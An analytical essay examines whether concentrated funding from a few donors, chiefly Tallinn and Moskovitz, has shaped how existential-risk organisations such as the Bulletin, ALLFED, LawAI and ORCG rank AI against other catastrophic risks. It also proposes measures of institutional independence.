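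The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has a tie to Jaan Tallinn, who has served on its Board of Sponsors. Albert Einstein set up this board in 1948 to give the Bulletin the support of eminent scientists. A separate group, the Science and Security Board, sets the Doomsday Clock each year after consulting the sponsors, so Tallinn can give an opinion but doesn't make the decision. This is a weaker tie than he had to CSER.

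In January 2026 the Bulletin moved the clock to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it had ever been. Its statement listed nuclear war first, then climate change, the misuse of biotechnology and the potential threat of AI. The Bulletin doesn't number its risks, so the order is only a rough guide to their rank, but nuclear weapons and climate change also came first in 2025. That year the Bulletin described AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. It warned about AI that picks targets in war, helps to design biological weapons and spreads false information. It gave much less attention to an AI escaping human control, the danger that most worried Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

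This is close to what the founder-effect hypothesis predicts. If experts on nuclear weapons had founded the study of existential risk, the field might well look like the Bulletin, which takes AI seriously but ranks it below nuclear weapons. But the Bulletin has founders too. Physicists who had helped to build the bomb started it to warn people about the bomb, and it didn't consider climate change when setting the clock until 2007. Its founders may have influenced its ranking as much as Yudkowsky influenced MIRI's. The contrast suggests that founders matter, but it can't show which institution's ranking is closer to what the evidence alone would support.

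### The Global Challenges Foundation

László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born investor who made a fortune on the Swedish stock market, founded the Global Challenges Foundation in Stockholm in 2012 and provided its original funding. He had written a book about environmental damage, poverty and political violence, and wanted better international institutions to deal with them. The foundation has funded other organizations' work in the field, including GCRI's work on nuclear war. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's lists for 2024 to 2026 show no grants to the foundation.

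Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the best known of its early reports, *12 Risks That Threaten Human Civilisation* (2015). The report put the probability that AI would end civilisation within a century at between zero and 10%. The top of that range was far above its estimates for nuclear war or extreme climate change. Because Armstrong worked for the founders, the report does not prove that a Swedish investor's foundation, with no linked money, reached their view of AI independently.

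The foundation's report for 2016 has the same problem. The foundation produced it with the Global Priorities Project, an effective-altruist group, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, then at Bostrom's institute, co-wrote it. Snyder-Beattie later led Open Philanthropy's biosecurity work, handled its 2019 grant to Johns Hopkins and recommended its $14 million gift to RAND.

More recently the foundation has asked specialists to write about one danger each. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* covers climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, asteroids and the use of AI in military decisions. It doesn't rank the five, and it discusses AI only in its military role, where the main fears are that commanders will trust machines too much or that a war will escalate too fast for people to stop it. AI has a smaller place than it had in 2015, although the technology has advanced enormously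 since then. The most likely reason is the change of authors, which suggests that the people who write such a report affect how much prominence it gives AI, even when the donor stays the same.

### The Millennium Project

Two American futurists, Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon, founded the Millennium Project in 1996 with help from an organization that supported the United Nations University. Gordon had worked on forecasting at RAND in the 1960s. The project connects groups of futurists in dozens of countries and publishes a regular report, *State of the Future*. Its past sponsors include the US Army, the Rockefeller Foundation, UN agencies and several large companies.

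In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $15,950 of Tallinn's money for the Millennium Project as general support, the smallest award in that round. RAND's technology centre received more than sixty times as much, although that grant was only about 0.2% of RAND's revenue. The Millennium Project's award is very unlikely to have set its agenda, and it came too late to explain the project's interest in AI, because Glenn was already leading a study of how to govern artificial general intelligence by 2023. If the grant was connected with that study, it is an example of selection by funders.

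A rule excluding every recipient of linked money would rule out a surprisingly wide range of organisations. In 2024 Tallinn gave $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, $300,000 to the statistics website Our World in Data and $75,000 to a conference on fairness in computing, whose organisers are more often critics of existential-risk research than participants in it. Any measure of independence needs a threshold for how much money disqualifies an institution, but $15,950 is an odd one to choose.

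The Millennium Project's personal ties are a better reason for doubt. In 2025 Glenn chaired an expert panel on artificial general intelligence for a council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly. The members included Tallinn, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has warned about loss of control over AI since before *Superintelligence* appeared. Their report urged the General Assembly to take up the subject without delay. Glenn may have reached that view long before he worked with Tallinn, and a UN panel on the subject would be expected to include people who had spent years on it. Still, the report is partly Tallinn's, so it can't be treated as the judgement of an outside body.

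For many years the project has organised its reports around its own list of priorities, fifteen Global Challenges that include climate change, clean water, organised crime and the status of women. The numbering is for convenience and doesn't rank them by danger. The 2025 report shows that Glenn considers advanced AI urgent, but it covered only that subject, so it is little evidence of whether he would put AI above nuclear war.

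### Which of them could serve as a clean comparison

The Bulletin is the best candidate of the five. It is older than the field, its main funders have come from outside it, and it compares AI with other dangers every year. Tallinn's seat among its sponsors counts slightly against it, but he is one adviser among many and the statement doesn't reflect his priorities. AI would presumably rank higher if he had much influence on the clock.

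A researcher can use the Global Challenges Foundation's recent reports, leaving out those of 2015 and 2016 and checking who wrote each chapter on AI. The foundation doesn't rank its risks, so the reports can only show how it describes AI and how much space it gives the subject. The Millennium Project would have been a fair choice until about 2023. Since then, Glenn has worked closely with people from the field, and this, rather than Tallinn's $15,950, is why the project's support for their view of AI no longer counts as separate evidence.

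RAND and the Johns Hopkins centre are unsuitable as independent cases in their present form. RAND's publications from before Matheny's appointment in 2022, and the centre's from before Open Philanthropy's first grant in 2016, are free of that influence and would be useful for a before-and-after comparison. However, they can't show how researchers at either institution would assess today's AI. Only the Bulletin offers both independence and a current ranking, but its founders had their own reasons for putting nuclear weapons first.

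## Organisations that took the same money to work on other risks

A researcher can also start with organisations that have both the lineage and linked money, and check whether they all work on AI. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) developed within effective altruism and has received about $2.9 million of Jaan Tallinn's money, but it studies how to feed people after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption.

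### Food without sunlight

David Denkenberger, an engineer, and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017. Denkenberger had already written a book on the subject with Joshua Pearce, *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2015). The founders saw that nobody else was working on food for a catastrophe of that size.

Smoke from burning cities or haze from a large enough volcanic eruption could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests worldwide. In its late 2025 appeal for donations, ALLFED gave a median estimate that a full-scale war between NATO and Russia would cut crop yields by about 35% through the change in climate, and by about another 20% through shortages of farm supplies.

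ALLFED looks for foods that need little sunlight and ways to keep water, heat and transport going if industry collapses. One of its 2025 studies found that moving cold-tolerant crops to places where they could still grow might roughly double food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. Others covered seaweed farms, protein from bacteria that feed on hydrogen, and converting household ovens into wood stoves.

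ALLFED reports that a 2025 review of publications on existential and global catastrophic risk, to which it contributed, found that four of the ten most prolific authors were associated with ALLFED. Food after a catastrophe is one of the field's main subjects by number of papers, but a very small one by funding. Denkenberger (2025), in *ALLFED emergency appeal*, put the yearly sum ALLFED needs at less than 1% of what effective altruists spend on AI safety.

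But Denkenberger writes that he has always thought AI safety should get more money in total than food. He argues only that an extra dollar for food now does about as much good as one for AI safety, because food gets so little funding. ALLFED is therefore a counterexample to the idea that lineage decides what an organisation works on, but not to the idea that lineage influences how its founders rank the risks.

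### The rise and fall of the grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave ALLFED most of its money for years. All of the awards were for general support.

| Year | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $10,000 | The fund's own donor-advised account |
| 2021 | $1,154,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2022 | $427,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2023 | $1,159,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2024 | $113,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
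| 2025 | $30,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2026 | $19,000, plus up to $92,000 in matching money | Jaan Tallinn |
| 2026 | $562,000 | Dustin Moskovitz |

Excluding the matching money, these awards total nearly $3.5 million, about four times what the fund recommended for CSER and GCRI together. ALLFED's award was the third largest in the round for the second half of 2021. Between 2021 and 2023 the fund recommended $2.74 million for ALLFED and nothing for MIRI itself, though MIRI may not have applied. In those years, at least, a group with no plans to work on AI could receive large awards from Tallinn's money.

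ALLFED grew accordingly. In its review of 2022, ALLFED (2022) reported taking on six research associates, four operations staff, five interns and 42 volunteers.

At the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that it would get far less from the fund than it had expected. Denkenberger attributed this to a shift in the fund's priorities towards AI safety. ALLFED's award for 2024 was less than a tenth of the previous year's, although Tallinn gave more in 2024 than he had pledged. In 2025 Denkenberger asked the Effective Altruism Forum's readers for $800,000 and warned that ALLFED would otherwise have to halve its budget.

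When some readers of its appeal asked why Open Philanthropy wasn't helping, ALLFED replied that it had never had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and that several of the funder's teams had discussed the appeal and decided ALLFED was not a fit. The teams gave no direct reason. So until 2026 ALLFED shared only one of the three main donors with the rest of the field.

The appeal fell short, and ALLFED halved its budget and reduced its team in June 2025. It moved some of the remaining staff to new roles and put several food projects on hold, but it didn't change its subject. It released 16 papers in 2025, the same number it had submitted to journals in 2024. Some of the 2025 work must have begun before the cuts, so their effect on its output may not show for another year or two.

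ALLFED did change how it presented its work to donors. In its 2025 appeals, it argued that AI might make nuclear war more likely, help somebody engineer a pandemic or a crop disease, or enable cyberattacks that shut down the power supply. A plan for feeding people afterwards would then also be a defence against AI risk. The argument is reasonable and ALLFED's staff may well believe it, but it is also what one would expect from a group whose donors had just turned to AI. Classifying ALLFED by its fundraising would put it closer to AI than classifying it by its research.

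ALLFED's funding partly recovered in 2026, thanks to Moskovitz, who gave it about thirty times as much as Tallinn did. Together, the two men's grants came to about half of the 2023 award. Open Philanthropy, which mostly spends Moskovitz's money, had turned ALLFED down in 2025. The most likely explanation for the difference is that other people advised Moskovitz in the fund's round.

Tallinn's lineage was the same in 2021 as in 2025, so it can't explain the fall by itself. AI advanced enormously in between, which probably persuaded Tallinn, or the recommenders whose advice he took, that AI had become more urgent than food. That would be a response to evidence, as the rival explanation predicts. But Tallinn had long worried about superhuman AI, so he was more likely than most donors to respond by giving still more to AI.

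### The claim that others moved to AI

Someone associated with ALLFED claimed in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that ALLFED's troubles were part of a pattern. According to the comment, ALLFED and GCRI had to shrink, and at least five other organisations had to move almost entirely to AI for funding reasons. The commenter gave no figures and admitted to being biased and unsure how much funding for other risks had fallen.

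One of the five is the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), formerly the Legal Priorities Project. EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* traces the idea to an effective-altruist group at Harvard Law School in 2018 and dates the founding to 2020. LawAI's own account of its history, in *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, does not mention effective altruism. It starts in 2019, when Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez met at Harvard and launched the project to find out where legal research would have the most impact.

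According to LawAI, its members looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions and "became convinced that AI represented the highest-priority legal challenge of our time". They also found little rigorous legal research on AI. LawAI now works only on AI, so the commenter is right about the move, but it does not mention money as a reason.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants don't show whether the Legal Priorities Project, now LawAI, turned to AI to attract funding. Tallinn gave it $265,000 in 2021, $115,000 in 2022 and $103,000 in 2023, and the fund has listed no grants to it since, under either name. Shrinking grants might lead an organisation to look for a subject that donors prefer, but if its leaders hoped that AI would win back Tallinn's support, it didn't. Other funders may have been more important, and LawAI has an obvious reason to leave them out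 of its history, since it advises governments and wants them to trust its independence.

LawAI's explanation is still believable. People who set out to find the single most important area for legal research are quite likely to end up working on one area. But the approach came from effective altruism, and by 2019 many effective altruists had already settled on AI. The founders' ideas could therefore have led the project to AI even if no donor had pushed it. LawAI's account is compatible with that, and also with Winter and Martínez simply having weighed the problems and reached the same conclusion.

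The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which advises Spanish-speaking countries on global catastrophic risks, supports the commenter's point better. JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, say that it started in February 2023 and that it aims to help those countries manage several kinds of global risk. By 2024 it had four programmes, on AI, pandemics, food after a loss of sunlight, and how governments manage risks in general.

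Its larger donors were interested only in AI, one of the four risks. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* (2024) records a grant of $212,510 over two years for a website about AI risk scenarios. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work* records another $110,000 for research and diplomacy on AI in Europe and Latin America. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, also supported ORCG's work on the European Union's AI rules. Unlike Tallinn's grants to ALLFED, the two Open Philanthropy grants were tied to AI.

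In November 2024, a month after the larger grant, ORCG's staff appealed for donations in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* (JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas, 2024). They wrote that AI work had funding but that most of the projects they planned in the other three areas would very probably not go ahead without help. The six planned projects included an exercise in which Argentine officials would practise for a nuclear or volcanic winter, and a study of how Mexican hospitals had coped with Covid. The six would have cost between 280,000 and 435,000 in total, presumably in dollars, about as much as Open Philanthropy was already paying for AI work. The following April ORCG published an *Emergency call for ORCG support*.

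ORCG's staff wanted to keep all four programmes, so the money narrowed what they could do without changing their minds about which risk matters most. But the appeal describes what staff feared would happen in 2025, and people asking for donations have a reason to make the outlook sound bad. ORCG had also come up with the idea for the AI website itself, before Open Philanthropy paid for it. Like Baum and Barrett at GCRI, ORCG's staff had several interests, and donors chose which ones to fund.

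The EA Hotel (formally CEEALAR) houses effective altruists while they study or work. When it narrowed its focus to catastrophic risks, a representative said this mainly reflected who was applying and the hotel's "(potential) funding sources". The same person thought AI was the most important cause anyway. In 2024 the hotel had little more than a month's money left when AISTOF, an AI safety fund, rescued it. CEEALAR (2024) then announced that it was "going all in" on AI safety that winter, though it had housed people working on the subject since it opened in 2018. Ujvari, also writing for the hotel, has since agreed that it must "align with funding realities" but says it is trying not to tie itself to one cause.

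The grants to the other two organisations on the list are easy to misread. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy* records $582,000 to promote policies against catastrophic risks in Australia. Open Philanthropy files this grant under AI alone, although its stated purpose is broader. Global Shield, which does similar work in the United States and Australia, received $2,320,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*, which is filed under both AI and biosecurity. These headings show which of Open Philanthropy's budgets the money came from, but not how the two groups divide their time, so they neither confirm nor refute the commenter's claim.

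Good Ancestors says in its crowdfunding appeal, *Good Ancestor Australia again*, that it doesn't want more than half its money to come from a single donor. This is a sensible aim, but it limits dependence on one donor only if somebody checks who originally gave the money. In 2026 Moskovitz gave Good Ancestors $521,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and its Open Philanthropy grants were probably his money too.

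### Growth without conversion

ALLFED and LawAI both had the lineage and the linked funding. ALLFED kept working on food, while LawAI moved to AI because, by its own account, its members judged AI more important. ALLFED's case shows that neither lineage nor linked funding forces an organisation to work on AI. But funders can still change the field's priorities by deciding which organisations grow, even if nobody changes their mind.

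Suppose a field has ten institutes of equal size, five working on AI and five on other risks. Its main donors then pay for the AI institutes to double in size and let the others shrink by half. AI's share of the researchers rises from 50% to 80%, although no institute or researcher has switched subject. ALLFED's losses after 2023 are a real example of this kind of shrinkage. The donors might have had excellent reasons, but the increase would reflect their judgement, not the researchers'.

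The choice of funders for other risks may narrow further. Giving What We Can, which helps people choose where to donate, reports in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund both planned to make their final grants in late 2026. It was considering a fund for nuclear weapons policy as one replacement, so some money for other risks will remain. But a survey of existing institutes can't include any that have closed for lack of money. If most of the closures are among groups like ALLFED, later surveys will show more agreement that AI comes first, even if no respondent has changed their view.

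## Whether dependence on a funder changes what researchers say

A field can look more united than it is if researchers keep their doubts to themselves because they need funding. In existential-risk research, there is good evidence that dependence on a few donors affects which topics researchers choose, and some evidence that fear of losing grants discourages criticism. There is very little evidence that donors punish critics or change what researchers conclude.

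### *Democratising Risk*

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, who worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, who worked at CSER, published *Democratising Risk*, a long criticism of the field that employed them. They argue that a single worldview, which they call the "techno-utopian approach", dominates the study of existential risk (Cremer and Kemp 2021). It combines a strong form of longtermism with transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in ways of living beyond the human, such as enhanced bodies or digital minds. Total utilitarianism aims for the greatest possible sum of well-being, so every extra happy life makes the world better.

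People who hold all three beliefs will think losing a technologically advanced future is about the worst thing that could happen. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity". A society that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would therefore count as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

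As evidence of dominance, they report that Bostrom's two main papers on existential risk had a combined 1,046 citations by May 2021, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and it is, because Bostrom's papers are older (2002 and 2013, compared with 2018). Even so, each of Bostrom's papers collected roughly five times as many citations per year as the other paper.

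Cremer and Kemp also argue that AI ranks high because the field looks for a single hazard that could kill everyone. Climate scientists have enough data to limit the stories anyone can tell about extinction from warming. Nobody has built a superintelligent machine, so nobody can yet rule out the stories about it, and the more speculative danger gets the higher priority. This plausibly explains why AI ranks above climate change, but it is less convincing for engineered pandemics, since nobody has seen a virus that could kill everyone either.

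They trace the worldview to Bostrom's early papers, so their version of the founder-effect hypothesis relies mainly on ideas. They discuss money mostly in a footnote, which names Musk, Buterin, Tallinn, Tuna and Moskovitz as sources of the field's funds. By their count on 1 December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other projects on global catastrophic risks, though they note that some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. They write that the worldview seems to appeal to important funders, and that donors often hold advisory positions in the field. As with Weiss-Blatt's tally, though, the donors may have funded the worldview because they already shared it.

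### Colleagues who feared for their grants

The paper's account of the field got less attention than Cremer's (2021) post about how it came to be published, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to Cremer, more than 20 people reviewed the paper before version 28 was published. Many of the effective altruists among them disagreed politely and improved the argument. Others, often senior scholars, said in private that criticising the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Some tried to stop the paper from being published. Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and that several people had privately thanked them for saying what those people did not dare to say.

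This is one side's account, and Cremer named nobody, to protect the reviewers' privacy. But she probably wasn't trying to make the funders look bad. She wrote that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fears were justified, and added in the discussion that her own dealings with people at Open Philanthropy suggested they were not.

The funders replied within days. William MacAskill, one of the philosophers who named effective altruism, offered to help find money for thorough criticism of the movement. The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many smaller donors, also said he was interested in paying for it. Open Philanthropy replied that whoever had predicted anger among funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Promises like these are easy to make when the whole community is watching, but critics can cite them if a later application fails.

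Another commenter, who was about to start work at Open Philanthropy, thought the fears made no sense. Open Philanthropy had steadily given grants to the Future of Humanity Institute, whose dozens of researchers had surely written things the funder disagreed with. CSER didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's database, so it had no grant to lose. This is a good argument about existing grants, but it is weaker for CSER, because a centre that has never had a grant from the field's largest donor may be especially careful not to spoil its chances.

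Cremer answered that the problem came from people with influence over junior researchers' jobs and grants, who had believed that Open Philanthropy would retaliate and had acted on that belief. If she is right, a tolerant donor can still have a chilling effect, because the effect depends on how grantees expect the donor to react, which a list of grants would not show.

Some readers thought the paper deserved its hostile reception. One called it poorly argued and far too broad, and said that researchers shouldn't lose funding for criticising the prevailing view, but may well lose it for doing so badly. The same reader conceded that people who hold the prevailing view will find it hard to tell the difference. This is a serious problem for grantmakers who try to judge quality alone. Arguments against what they believe usually look weaker to them than arguments for it, so they can unintentionally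 come to favour work whose conclusions they agree with.

The paper's origins may have added to the hostility. It began as a draft by Kemp and Phil Torres, a former longtermist who had become one of the movement's fiercest critics. Cremer, who posts on the forum as CarlaZoeC, later said that she and Kemp had stopped working with Torres and rewritten the paper, partly so that effective altruists would give it a fair hearing. But she said the reviewers whose reactions she had described knew nothing about the earlier draft.

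### What happened afterwards

The available records contain no sign that donors punished either author. Some time after publication, CarlaZoeC wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind" to her. She also recalled that FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was then one of the movement's biggest donors, had been interested in funding several projects she cared about. She sent MacAskill some suggestions for reform, including ways to test decentralised funding. He said he would pass them to his team, but she heard nothing more.

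Two months after FTX collapsed in November 2022, Cremer (2023), in *How effective altruists ignored risk*, described existential risk as a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" and said that much of its methodology had made no sense to her and Kemp. Kemp kept his connection with CSER and continued to publish on climate catastrophe and societal collapse.

The two institutes' funding is also poor evidence of retaliation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has listed no grant to CSER since the paper appeared, but CSER may not have applied, and it received its $1 million from the Future of Life Institute two years later. The University of Oxford, not a donor, closed the Future of Humanity Institute.

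The lack of known reprisals doesn't show how much criticism goes unwritten. When a reader of another critical post on the forum asked for examples of suppressed work, the writers replied that if fear prevents people from publishing, there will be few examples to show. They are right, but there would also be few examples if almost nobody were afraid. The testimony of Cremer, Kemp and the people who thanked them shows that some researchers censored themselves, but not how many.

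### Muehlhauser's explanation

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, tried to correct what he saw as common misconceptions about its grants. His main point was that people can infer very little from a refusal. Open Philanthropy turns down most of the projects it considers, often because it has too few staff, has other priorities that quarter or thinks another donor would better suit the project. He said most of the guesses he had heard about its reasons were wrong.

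Muehlhauser also denied that grantees have to agree with Open Philanthropy. He said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental premises, including some who doubted that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Grantees often argued with each other and sometimes campaigned for opposite policies. Most of its AI funding went to training people and to basic research, because Open Philanthropy was unsure how large the risk was and what would reduce it.

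If the figure of hundreds is right, it is the best evidence that Open Philanthropy doesn't buy conclusions. But Muehlhauser gave only a few examples, and he didn't say how much of the money went to people who doubt the risk. He later posted a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. Two people on it were journalists whom Open Philanthropy had never funded, and he corrected the list when a reader noticed. Even the correct entries show only that grantees feel free to criticise AI companies, which is different from criticising the organisation that pays them.

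A commenter objected that Open Philanthropy's tolerance of criticism might not be what matters, because it mostly recommends grants. The commenter estimated that about 95% of the money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and guessed that criticising Moskovitz was riskier than criticising Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, especially for his own team. By 2025 other donors were supplying about a fifth of the money, so the figure is too high for that year, though Good Ventures remained by far the largest source.

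Muehlhauser confirmed that the donor's preferences limit some grants. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for certain kinds of right-of-centre work on AI policy. He said this made little difference, because Open Philanthropy recommended such projects to other donors, who had millions of dollars available and too few good proposals. The commenter doubted this and thought Open Philanthropy didn't know many of the people who could do the work. Either way, applicants for this work have to find a donor other than the field's largest.

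### Measurements from other fields

Researchers have studied the effects of sponsorship most thoroughly in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared industry-funded drug or device studies with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

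Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Six papers also compared studies' conclusions with their results, and found that the two agreed less often in industry-sponsored studies.

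Industry studies did about as well as the others on standard checks for bias, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who got which treatment. So careless methods, the usual explanation, don't account for the sponsor's advantage. It must come from something those checks miss, such as the choice of a weak rival drug for comparison. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would be selection by funders and would not require anyone to distort a result.

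More recent figures are similar. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials* (2019–2022) found that 92% of heavily cited trials funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded partly by industry.

 

A study's results and conclusions can also differ in how much they favour the funder. In animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, industry-sponsored experiments found smaller benefits than independent ones, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Yet 18 of the 19 industry studies reached conclusions favouring the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. With so few studies, the difference in conclusions could be due to chance.

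The closest parallel for how funders might affect researchers' choice of topic is research on social media. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in leading journals and found that 49% had at least one author with recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Such ties were especially common in research on why users share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work, which is the subject most likely to embarrass the companies. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support.

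Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim that money caused this pattern. They counted joint projects and past jobs as well as grants, and companies may choose to work with people who already study users, so a field's topics could shift without any researcher changing subject. Existential-risk research has better evidence of causation, because GCRI's output rose and fell with Gordon Irlam's grants. Filippa Lentzos's complaint about biosecurity was also about topics.

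Money from technology companies is common in AI research too. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 of 33 (58%) had. The share among all the professors who worked on AI was also 58%, so the companies seem to have been funding AI researchers in general rather than making a special effort to win over ethicists.

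Abdalla and Abdalla measured how many professors had taken the money, but not how it affected their work. For evidence of effects, they turn to the tobacco industry, whose internal papers became public through lawsuits. Its research council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly on subjects unrelated to the harm done by smoking, and refused proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. They also describe a clear case of retaliation, in which Imperial Tobacco stopped paying for a conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty after students there helped bring charges against a chain of shops for selling tobacco to a minor. Nobody has produced a comparable case against Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy.

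### What the donors stand to gain

Evidence from the drug industry applies only partly to these donors. A drug company earns money when a trial favours its product, whether or not the product works. Tallinn and Moskovitz don't sell the conclusion that AI is dangerous. If they want to prevent a catastrophe, they have a reason to want honest research, because they will have wasted their money if they are wrong about which catastrophe is most likely. They may still dislike hearing that they have been wrong for fifteen years, but that is a weaker motive than profit.

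Outcomes are also harder to compare in existential risk research than in drug trials. Drug trials resemble one another, usually list their funders and often reach a clear conclusion for or against a product. Papers on existential risk address very different questions from one another, and few of them rank the dangers. This field has no equivalent of the 1.27 from medicine, and it would be a mistake to apply that figure here.

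In one respect, dependence on a funder may be worse in existential-risk research than in medical research. A medical researcher who offends a company can apply to governments, charities or a rival company. Someone who studies human extinction has far fewer funders to apply to, and the main donors share advisers and often fund the same groups.

Both men have also had a financial interest in AI. In 2021 Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had earlier invested in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Moskovitz's fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which builds AI models. Either man may since have sold or given away some of his shares, but their grantees have had reason to see both as investors in the industry the grantees study.

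It is not obvious which conclusions would make an investor in Anthropic richer. Talk of superhuman machines might attract more investment, and expensive safety rules might keep out smaller competitors. A ban on building such machines would make the investor poorer. The most profitable view would probably be that AI is extremely powerful and that careful companies should build it. Cremer and Kemp criticize something close to this view. They point out that the field's best-known books recommend research to make advanced AI safe but seldom consider stopping it, although the scholars who wrote them are willing to restrict dangerous biology.

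But the donors have also paid for work that could cost them money. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the largest systems, and Tallinn has kept funding MIRI, which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Muehlhauser said that groups funded on Open Philanthropy's advice regularly propose rules that nearly all the leading AI companies seem to oppose.

These donors' investments also can't explain why they came to rank AI so high, because the investments came later. Tallinn read Yudkowsky in 2007, before DeepMind or Anthropic existed, and Open Philanthropy made AI a priority area five years before Anthropic's first large funding round. The investments could still make a grantee hesitate to publish an attack on Anthropic.

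## How to define and measure an institution's independence

Whether CSER is independent of effective altruism and the rationalists depends on what "independent" means. Its largest recorded funder, Templeton, belonged to neither community, but Tallinn helped to found CSER. GCRI is almost the reverse, because two outsiders founded it and Tallinn later paid for much of its work. A researcher comparing such institutions needs to separate at least five kinds of independence: of founding, money, governance, staff and ideas. The measures below all count ties, so a high figure means little independence.

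| Kind | What to measure | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Founding | Ties that the founders, first manager and first donor had before the institution opened | Founders' CVs, early announcements, interviews |
| Money | The linked share of income and the effective number of funders | Funders' lists of grants, tax filings, audited accounts |
| Governance | The share of votes that donors or linked people hold, and who appoints the director | Board lists, charity registers, university rules |
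| Staff | The share of researchers with earlier jobs at, or grants from, linked organisations | CVs, staff lists, lists of grants to individuals |
| Ideas | The share of publications that adopt the founders' definitions or arguments | Reference lists and the papers themselves |

### Founding

A simple founding score gives an institution one point for each yes to three questions. Did any founder have a tie to either community before the institution opened? Did its first manager have one? Was its first funding linked to either community? CSER scores three because its co-founder Tallinn had already given money to Yudkowsky's institute, its first manager Ó hÉigeartaigh came from Bostrom's, and Tallinn made the seed gift.

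GCRI scores zero on the first two questions because Baum and Barrett came from risk analysis and ran the institute themselves. The third can't be scored until a researcher finds out who was behind Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, which gave GCRI $8,400 in one of the institute's first two recorded grants. The answer could change GCRI's founding score by a third, but it would change the linked share of its money by less than half a percentage point.

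This score makes CSER look like a creation of the two communities, because one linked founder is enough for a yes, and Rees and Price don't affect the result. Using the share of founders who are linked instead gives one in three, but leaves out the manager. Neither version measures how much each person influenced the centre.

Institutions' own histories can also mislead. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* introduces CSER's founders as a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist, and describes Tallinn as a co-founder of Skype. A researcher relying on that description would probably record no tie. LawAI's account of its origins leaves out the effective-altruist group at Harvard that another account puts at the beginning. It is safer to check what each founder was doing in the few years before the institution opened.

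### Two formulas for money

The most direct measure of financial ties is the linked share:

linked share = linked money ÷ total income

Each grant counts under its original donor, even if it arrived through another funder.

The linked share doesn't show how badly an institution would suffer if it lost a donor. The effective number of funders is better for that:

effective number of funders = 1 ÷ (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

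The effective number of funders is 1/Σs², where each s is one funder's share of the institution's income. If four funders give a quarter each, every square is 1/16, the squares add up to 1/4, and the effective number is 4. If one of the four gives 70% and the others give 10% each, the squares add up to 0.52 and the effective number falls to 1.9. Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how far a few companies dominate a market.

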